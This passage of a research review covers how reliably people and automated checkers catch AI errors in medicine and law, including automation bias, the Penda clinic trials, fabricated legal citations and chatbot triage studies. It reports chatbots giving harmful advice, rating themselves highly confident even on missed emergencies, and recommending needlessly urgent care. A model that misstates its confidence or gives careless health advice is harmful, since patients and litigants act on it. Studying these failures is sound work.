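Other medical checkers have had similar precision. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), 52% to 57% of a model's hallucination flags on clinical notes were correct, and many of the false flags were on legitimate summarizing. A detector used in *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, had a precision of 36% to 57%, so the researchers had a second model reread every flag. *CuraView* (2026) did better on one class of error in discharge summaries, with 76.5% precision and 90.9% recall. It warns that frequent false alarms wear down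 physicians' trust and attention.

The results also depend on how strict the checker is told to be. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied 565 notes by three AI scribes, programs that draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. One model searched for possible errors, and two models from different companies then tried to refute them. By this method, 31% of the notes contained at least one error. The researchers repeated the refutation stage for a fifth of the notes, changing only the instruction, from strict to lenient. The share of possible errors that the models confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

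A physician who reviewed a sample from the strict version agreed with 20 of 21 confirmed errors. But the physician also judged all nine rejected candidates in the sample to be real errors, so a strict checker can be precise and still miss many of them. A hospital comparing two products by their error rates therefore needs to know what instructions the checker received.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

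Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept, so that neither raises a flag:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims pass both models. At a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% do.

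A common precaution is to use a checker from a different model family. In tests of 15 open models, with verdicts read from their activations, this lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example, the share of false claims that both accept would fall from 9.8% to 8.2%. A checker that accepts only 10% of false claims would lower that share to 6.3%, even with the correlation still at 0.36. When the tests measured the effect of mixing families on this share, it fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the activations and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The models in these tests judged fixed claims, and their errors may overlap more when one checks another's writing.

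A more accurate model is not necessarily a more independent checker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

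Models may also favor text written by other models. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) had six open models choose between a discharge summary written by a person and one written by a model. When they reversed the order of the two summaries, all six models switched to the model-written one more often than to the human-written one.

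Even a different type of model can share these errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had the decision model Jev and three language models grade texts that included chatbot replies about health. When Jev made its most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

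Demir halved the number of wrong citations by pairing a decision model with a text-generating model. The tasks differ, but his result was probably better partly because he sent disagreements to a person instead of letting another model settle them. A database can settle whether a cited case exists, because its records do not depend on what either model learned in training.

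## Review by doctors, lawyers and judges

People still have to clear the false alarms that automatic checkers raise and decide whether a source supports a claim. Hospitals, law firms and courts therefore rely on human review of a model's output before it takes effect.

To catch an error, reviewers need enough knowledge to recognize it, time to look for it and access to the sources. They also need to judge independently of the model's suggestion and have the power to reject it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, both lawyers had the power to stop the brief, but Schwartz lacked proper access to federal cases.

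Having enough time for review is often the hardest condition to meet, because people use language models to save time. A model can summarize patient records in seconds, but a physician needs about 10 minutes to evaluate the summary.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to meet some of these conditions. High-risk systems include those that help judges research and interpret facts and law, as well as medical devices with AI that an outside body must assess. A law firm's drafting tool is generally not considered high-risk.

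Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, even when it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
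- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article specifies how much time reviewers should have or what share of errors they must catch. An organization could therefore have trained overseers with full authority who still miss most errors.

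### How strongly wrong advice pulls

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and doctors knew of it long before chatbots. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

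*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% for very experienced ones, so experience helped but did not fully protect them.

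In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered the limits of language models and how to evaluate their output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

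Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial does not separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

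Other experiments have produced much lower figures, partly because their totals include cases where the advice was right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave up a correct judgment for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports harm from adopting wrong advice in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The tool, which reads images, was wrong in only 120 of these observations, so about one in ten of its wrong suggestions caused harm, still far less than with the mammograms.

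Workload may explain part of the variation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes older research in which people skipped their own checks most often when they had a lot to attend to. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure made the pathologists' errors larger when they followed wrong advice, but it did not make them follow wrong advice more often.

### Doctors with a model, and the model alone

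*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but the physicians who had it made little use of its better answers.

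Later trials found more benefit from AI assistance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2025 trial in which GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about patient care but made them slower, and a 2026 trial in which AI advice improved diagnosis. Physicians using the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a study of skin diseases, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer with sources from CORA, a retrieval system built on an open model, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

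The published counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer. They ended up right in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, but wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right.

More generally, let m be the model's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer replaces with right ones, and o the share of its right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. Then

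accuracy after review = m(1 − o) + (1 − m)c

and review improves on the model only if (1 − m)c > m × o. In the CORA study, c was 34% and o was 10%. Since right answers were seven times as common as wrong ones, c would have had to be more than seven times as large as o.

Raising accuracy through review becomes harder as models improve. If a model is 87.5% accurate and a reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of its right answers, the reviewer must correct 14% of its wrong answers to match the model's accuracy. If the model is 98% accurate, the reviewer must correct 98% of its wrong answers. But this calculation counts all errors equally, so review can still be worthwhile if reviewers catch the most dangerous errors and make only minor ones themselves.

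Reviewers help most when the model is unreliable. In the Qazi trial, physicians given flawed advice still named the correct leading diagnosis in 76% of cases. If the planted errors made the leading diagnosis wrong, the advice alone would have been correct in at most half of cases.

Microsoft's latest study, published in *Science* in October 2026, compared physicians with an AI system instead of pairing them. The system, MAI-DxO, works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The Korean article *의사보다 낫네* (Park, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

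According to Park, TechCrunch objected that the physicians were internists and general practitioners, while specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital on a study of real patients. A generalist who overruled the system at every disagreement would often replace a right diagnosis with a wrong one, though the simulation's results do not show how well physicians would review its advice.

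### The Penda clinics in Kenya

Most trials use written cases, in which no one can be harmed and the relevant facts are already provided. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, provides evidence from ordinary care. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, reverses the usual order of review by having GPT-4o check the clinician's notes in the background. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow bell means there is a comment. A red pop-up signals a serious problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing. The clinician can still reject the advice.

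Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, analyzed 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians a tool called AI Consult. Physicians who did not know about the tool rated the notes of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

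In the first month, many of them did not act on the alerts. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same share as in the other group, where the tool ran invisibly. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors that month were too small to rule out chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. Unresolved red alerts fell to 20% of visits, while the share in the other group stayed at 40%.

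OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes, so better documentation may have looked like better care. They also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Patients' own reports did not differ significantly between the groups. Of those who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better.

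*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial at Penda that measured patient outcomes directly. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated an effect between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible. Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes.

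An expert panel in the trial also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases and partly followed it in 57%. The panel judged as unjustified 72% of the clinicians' decisions on whether to follow the advice. The main weakness seems to have been that clinicians disregarded good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

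An earlier version of the tool showed evidence of both problems. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from 2024. The tool gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of them the advice ended up in the final record. In 118 visits, however, the final record no longer contained a risk that had been in the clinician's first notes.

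Penda's own audit of 100 cases with the early version had found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of advice was harmful, the chance that a random sample of 100 would contain no harmful advice is about 3 in 10,000. The two groups of reviewers therefore probably applied different standards, which makes it hard to determine how dangerous a tool is from expert review of its output.

### Loss of skill

Review also depends on skills that people may lose if a machine does most of the work. The best-known measurement of this loss comes from Polish endoscopists who used AI to find polyps during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI before and after their centers introduced it. The share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

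The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop, and the AI analyzed images instead of generating text. For both reasons, doctors who use chatbots may not lose diagnostic skill at a similar rate.

The Penda study suggests the opposite. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that do not trigger alerts, although the lower error rates suggest that this was not the only reason for the fall. Unlike users of the other tool, Penda's clinicians had to form their own judgment before the tool responded, which may help explain the different results.

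### Review inside law firms and judges' chambers

Lawyers can find out whether a case exists by looking it up. When they miss a nonexistent case, it is usually because they did not look it up, even at firms with rules on AI.

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 federal case in Alabama, a partner at the large firm Butler Snow used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions. He knew the firm required approval before its lawyers used AI for legal research, but he did not ask for it or check the citations. Neither the colleague who had drafted the motions nor the head of their practice group checked the additions, and the motions were filed with citations to invented cases. The firm's policy restricted who could use AI, but no step in its process stopped unchecked citations from being filed.

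Lawyers can also skip review when work passes between firms. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, another 2025 case, a lawyer at one firm produced an outline with several AI tools and sent it to a second firm, which used it in a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the brief's 27 citations. About nine were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge overseeing the dispute, wrote that the authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he looked them up.

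Judges' chambers have made the same mistake. In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities suit against the drug company CorMedix. The opinion misstated case outcomes and contained false quotations. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. His order named parties who were not in the case and misquoted the law.

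The judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October. In New Jersey, an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy. In Mississippi, a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help write the draft. Both drafts went onto the public docket before the chambers had completed their usual review. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence of how easily a draft can bypass review than of how well judges spot errors. In response, Wingate required that a second clerk review every draft and that printed copies of all cited cases be attached.

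### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, such as recognizing when an algorithm is wrong. In his view, the policies also legitimize flawed tools, because an agency can defend a questionable algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. He adds that they shift responsibility from those who chose the tool to the staff who use it.

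Green would keep human oversight, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review these justifications before an agency could adopt the tool. Article 14 has no comparable test of whether overseers catch errors.

Defenders of oversight can reply that the objection depends on the task. Any lawyer with database access can reliably look up a citation, so a rule requiring it is realistic. Spotting a plausible but wrong diagnosis in a few minutes is much harder, so Green's demand for evidence is more persuasive there. Defenders can also reply that physicians often do better with a model than without one, but this is a weaker argument because it supports using the model rather than having physicians review it. The physicians in the CORA study did worse than the system they were reviewing.

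The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, even if they had little control over what happened. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

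This description fits a clinician who must approve dozens of AI-written notes in a shift without time to compare them with recordings. It fits the lawyers in *Mata* much less well, since they had weeks to look up the cases. Employers determine whether reviewers have a realistic chance of catching an error, although courts and legislatures decide who pays for it.

### Designs that aim to improve review

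One proposal is that reviewers should answer before seeing the model's advice, so that they have their own judgment to compare with it. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to commit to a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong, so the procedure did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. In the 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* describes, physicians improved whether the AI's opinion came first or second.

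Answering first also does not stop people from abandoning correct answers. The physicians in the CORA study all answered first, yet they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

Showing sources similarly helps when CORA is right and hurts when it is wrong. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer 77% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34% if none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician resisted the wrong answer 92% of the time if no source seemed to support it, and 35% if at least one did. These last two figures come from 25 and 23 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random. Still, the figures fit the concern that a real source cited for the wrong point is more persuasive than an invented one.

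Explaining AI recommendations has not solved the problem either. *AI Consilium* cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

Specific warnings have worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 AI-trained physicians on six cases. Each case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three models from different families supplied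 the ratings. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit may be smaller in practice, because other models are more likely to notice an error planted by a researcher than one they would make themselves.

Reviewing only flagged cases saves time, but it works only if few errors remain in the unflagged cases. Korom and colleagues measured how often physicians found a clinician's error in visits grouped by their final AI Consult color.

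| Part of the visit | Error rate, red | Error rate, yellow | Error rate, green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |

The colors helped identify visits with errors in diagnosis or treatment, but gave almost no information about errors in the choice of tests. A clinic that reviewed only red visits would miss the errors in a fifth of the green diagnoses and a third of the green treatments, so it would also need to check a random sample of green visits to estimate how many errors it was missing.

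Penda also had to limit the number of flags. In early tests, its tool raised red alerts for many gaps in patients' histories. The gaps were real, but closing them all would have taken more documentation than the clinics could manage. Penda relaxed the threshold so that clinicians wouldn't ignore the alerts altogether.

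## Protecting patients and litigants who use chatbots alone

In Penda's clinics, a clinician examined the patient before the software gave feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot at home gets no examination, and nobody reviews the answer. Users choose which facts to mention without knowing which ones matter, often cannot judge the reply, and may act on it within minutes. An error can also keep them from seeing a professional who would notice it. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on seeking care, cites a survey in which 41% of people who get health information from AI said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

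### What people did with a chatbot's help

A model that can produce the right answer may still not get it across to a lay user. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this difference in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to handle as if they were at home. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from staying home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

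The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web) or no chatbot. The last group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly web searches and their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
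| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people with one, and they had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

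Part of the loss occurred because participants did not give the models all the facts. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and participants mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of these. Small differences in wording also affected the models' advice. Two people described a brain hemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

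In at least a third of all conversations, participants also failed to name any relevant condition after the model had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the models in the study already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given all the facts. A newer model would therefore help these users mainly through better questions and clearer advice. Developers cannot easily test this with simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the simulated patients did better than real people, and the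 simulated results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. The researchers recommend testing with human users before any public release.

### Missed emergencies and needless alarms

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. For each variation, the product had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. It chose the 24-to-48-hour option in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). It also recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of responses to cases that needed only monitoring at home, but it never recommended the emergency department for these cases.

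The 52% figure comes from just four cases about two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In an additional test on stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health did not miss an emergency in any of its 128 responses.

The figure also depends on the test's format, which forced a choice between four letters and did not allow questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six other models. On the four emergency cases, the models chose too low a level of care 17% of the time in the original format and 50% when they answered a patient-style message in their own words. In all of these free-text misses, the models recommended same-day care, which the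 scale ranks below emergency care. Many free-text answers also depended on something the patient was supposed to check or report. The share of emergencies that such products miss is therefore uncertain. Which ones they miss is clearer, since all the misses in the original format were on one of the asthma cases, where the danger lies in how the attack is developing.

The balance of errors was different in psychiatric triage, where chatbots mostly recommended care that was too urgent. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that 97% of all 786 errors were of this kind. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. The study was designed so that a quarter of the cases were emergencies. The share is probably much smaller in ordinary use, so needless alarms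 would outnumber missed emergencies by even more. The test messages also contained every relevant fact and had a median length of 564 words, while one of Bean's participants might have typed a sentence or two.

Some chatbots rarely raise needless alarms. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 were too cautious in only 5% to 7% of responses. In the high-risk cases, however, they recommended too little care 8%, 16% and 22% of the time, respectively.

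### People who go to court without a lawyer

Hicks notes that most court decisions about AI-invented material involve self-represented litigants. Pfefferkorn reports in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the American cases in Charlotin's database up to October 2025 included 160 with self-represented litigants and 114 with lawyers or paralegals. Liu and colleagues report that the self-represented share has risen every year.

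These litigants also use AI because it gives them help they did not have before. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For two decades, about 11% involved a self-represented party. In fiscal year 2025, the share was 16.8%. It rose mostly in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task is to write a well-organized account of the facts, and did not rise in patent and securities cases. An AI detector flagged 1% of sampled complaints in 2023 and 18% in early 2026. Shah and Levy do not claim to prove that AI caused the increase, but nothing similar happened in the preceding 20 years.

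Judges see some benefit in litigants' use of chatbots. In Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, Vera Scanlon, a chief magistrate judge in New York, says she has seen "better pleadings" from self-represented litigants. She also describes a brief that seemed to make sense until she found that it cited nonexistent cases.

Better-written filings have not visibly led to better results for litigants who represent themselves. Shah and Levy found little change in how their cases end, though the number of docket entries these cases generate in their first 180 days had risen by 158% by 2025. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* cites other data suggesting that courts dismiss AI-drafted suits earlier and more often. That could be because AI makes weak cases easier to file, so the dismissals do not show that AI harmed anyone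 with a good case.

Courts have observed that self-represented litigants often don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. Those who do know usually don't subscribe to a legal database. Even if they find a case the chatbot cited, they may be unable to tell whether it supports their argument.

### Warnings and disclaimers

The easiest remedy is a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes or does not provide medical or legal advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that people use health chatbots to decide on care whether or not there is a disclaimer. A notice on every answer also doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong.

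Warnings about individual answers worked better for physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, but they require a way to tell good answers from bad ones. The chatbots' own confidence does not provide one. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked chatbots to rate their confidence, 96% of the ratings were "high", including the ratings for all 23 missed emergencies.

User ratings are not a reliable guide to a medical chatbot's accuracy, because a patient cannot tell whether a plausible diagnosis is correct. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) examined customized medical chatbots that people had published in OpenAI's store. An automated assessment gave between 25% and 30% of a sample of 1,500 low scores for factual accuracy. Among the 1,000 most used, neither the number of conversations nor the reviews had any meaningful relationship with accuracy.

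General warnings have not been enough for lawyers either. Pfefferkorn notes that dozens of new cases followed the American Bar Association's formal opinion on AI in July 2024, despite wide news coverage. Self-represented litigants are less likely than lawyers to see such an opinion.

### Refusal and referral

A chatbot can instead decline to answer and send the user to a doctor or lawyer. How much this harms the user depends on what they do next. In Bean's experiment, people without a chatbot did at least as well as those with one, so a refusal would have done the average participant little harm. But the people without a chatbot could search the web, and the scenarios mostly concerned common conditions.

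The result could be different for someone who would otherwise do nothing. In the test by Wu and colleagues, doing nothing risked severe harm more often than following even the worst model's advice. However, those cases came from physicians consulting specialists, not from patients at home.

Advice to hire a lawyer also does not help a person who cannot afford one. A narrower refusal would probably preserve more of the chatbot's benefit. The chatbot could decline to cite any case it has not retrieved from a database, but still explain deadlines and help the litigant describe what happened. Much of the growth in self-represented cases is in areas where the account of the facts matters most, and a complaint needs few case citations.

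### Asking questions before giving advice

Doctors do not expect patients to know which facts matter, so they ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis.

In one example, a patient typed "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". ChatGPT recommended sips of water and bland food, listed warning signs, and asked about major medical conditions only at the end. A patient who stopped reading early would never mention having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection, which could mean the vomiting was a sign of ketoacidosis.

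Hua and colleagues then tested three models on four such cases, with and without a short instruction to ask the questions most likely to change how urgent the case seemed, correct dangerous plans, recommend a level of care and write a summary for the patient to read to a clinician. In 9 of the 12 conversations without the instruction, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. This never happened with the instruction, and the models wrote a usable summary in 10 of 12 conversations, compared with none without it.

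The instruction was less effective at getting the models to ask the right questions. In the vomiting case, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply, and none did without the instruction. The experiment was small, with each case run once per model and condition, and the patients were scripted or simulated. Simulated patients predicted real behavior poorly in Bean's study, so it is unclear whether real people would answer the questions or give up. Still, the instruction is easy to add, and it addresses a failure that Bean and colleagues observed directly.

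### Emergency escalation

Developers can also add a separate safeguard that detects emergencies and directs the user to help. ChatGPT Health has a banner linking to a suicide hotline, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it appeared inconsistently. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results. Only 4 of 14 versions of suicidal thoughts triggered the banner. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had, although a specific method usually indicates greater danger.

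A chatbot's answer does not reliably make up for a missing banner. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4. Advice can also be useless in practice, as when one model in Bean's study advised a British participant to call a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

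Correct advice to seek emergency care helps only if the person follows it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of dedicated triage tools, cites a study in which 53% of patients whom the tool classed as emergencies had no emergency visit within 48 hours. Some may have recovered or gone elsewhere, but others may have ignored the advice, and frequent needless alarms would give people a reason to ignore it. *CARE-Bench* identifies a related problem with answers that mix home care advice, emergency warnings and questions, which leave the user unable to tell what to do first.

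### Court guidance and free case law

Liu and colleagues propose that courts cover AI in the guides they already publish for self-represented litigants. The guides would explain in plain language that chatbots invent cases and how to check whether a case exists. This would address the lack of awareness that courts have observed, but experience with lawyers suggests that many readers would still not check.

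Guidance to verify citations is also of little use to people who cannot access the cases. The US federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and the free American collections have gaps. In Canada, the free database CanLII largely removes this obstacle. People may still not search it, but its availability makes it fair to expect them to, as the Canadian tribunal did. Free access helps mainly against fabricated cases, because a layperson may read a real case without noticing that the chatbot misrepresented it.

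Liu and colleagues warn that without such support, the threat of sanctions may lead self-represented litigants to give up AI while opponents with lawyers and databases continue to use it.

### Laws on chatbots that act as professionals

Some legislatures have turned to licensing. In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but not to conduct therapy with clients. A narrower California law, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI products from using titles or wording that imply a health care license. In early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, New York legislators were considering a bill to ban generative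 AI from giving legal advice and let people sue the owners of chatbots that do.

Banning chatbots from posing as professionals would do users almost no harm, because they could still get the information without a false reason to trust it. The ban could apply to products with names such as "Instant Diagnosis AI", which Ogundoyin and colleagues cite as a misleading signal of authority. Enforcement may be difficult, since the same group's automated assessment rated 54% of the 1,000 most used medical chatbots in OpenAI's store as likely to violate the company's own policies. The ban also would not make the answers more accurate, and people can trust a chatbot that claims no credentials, as Bean's participants did.

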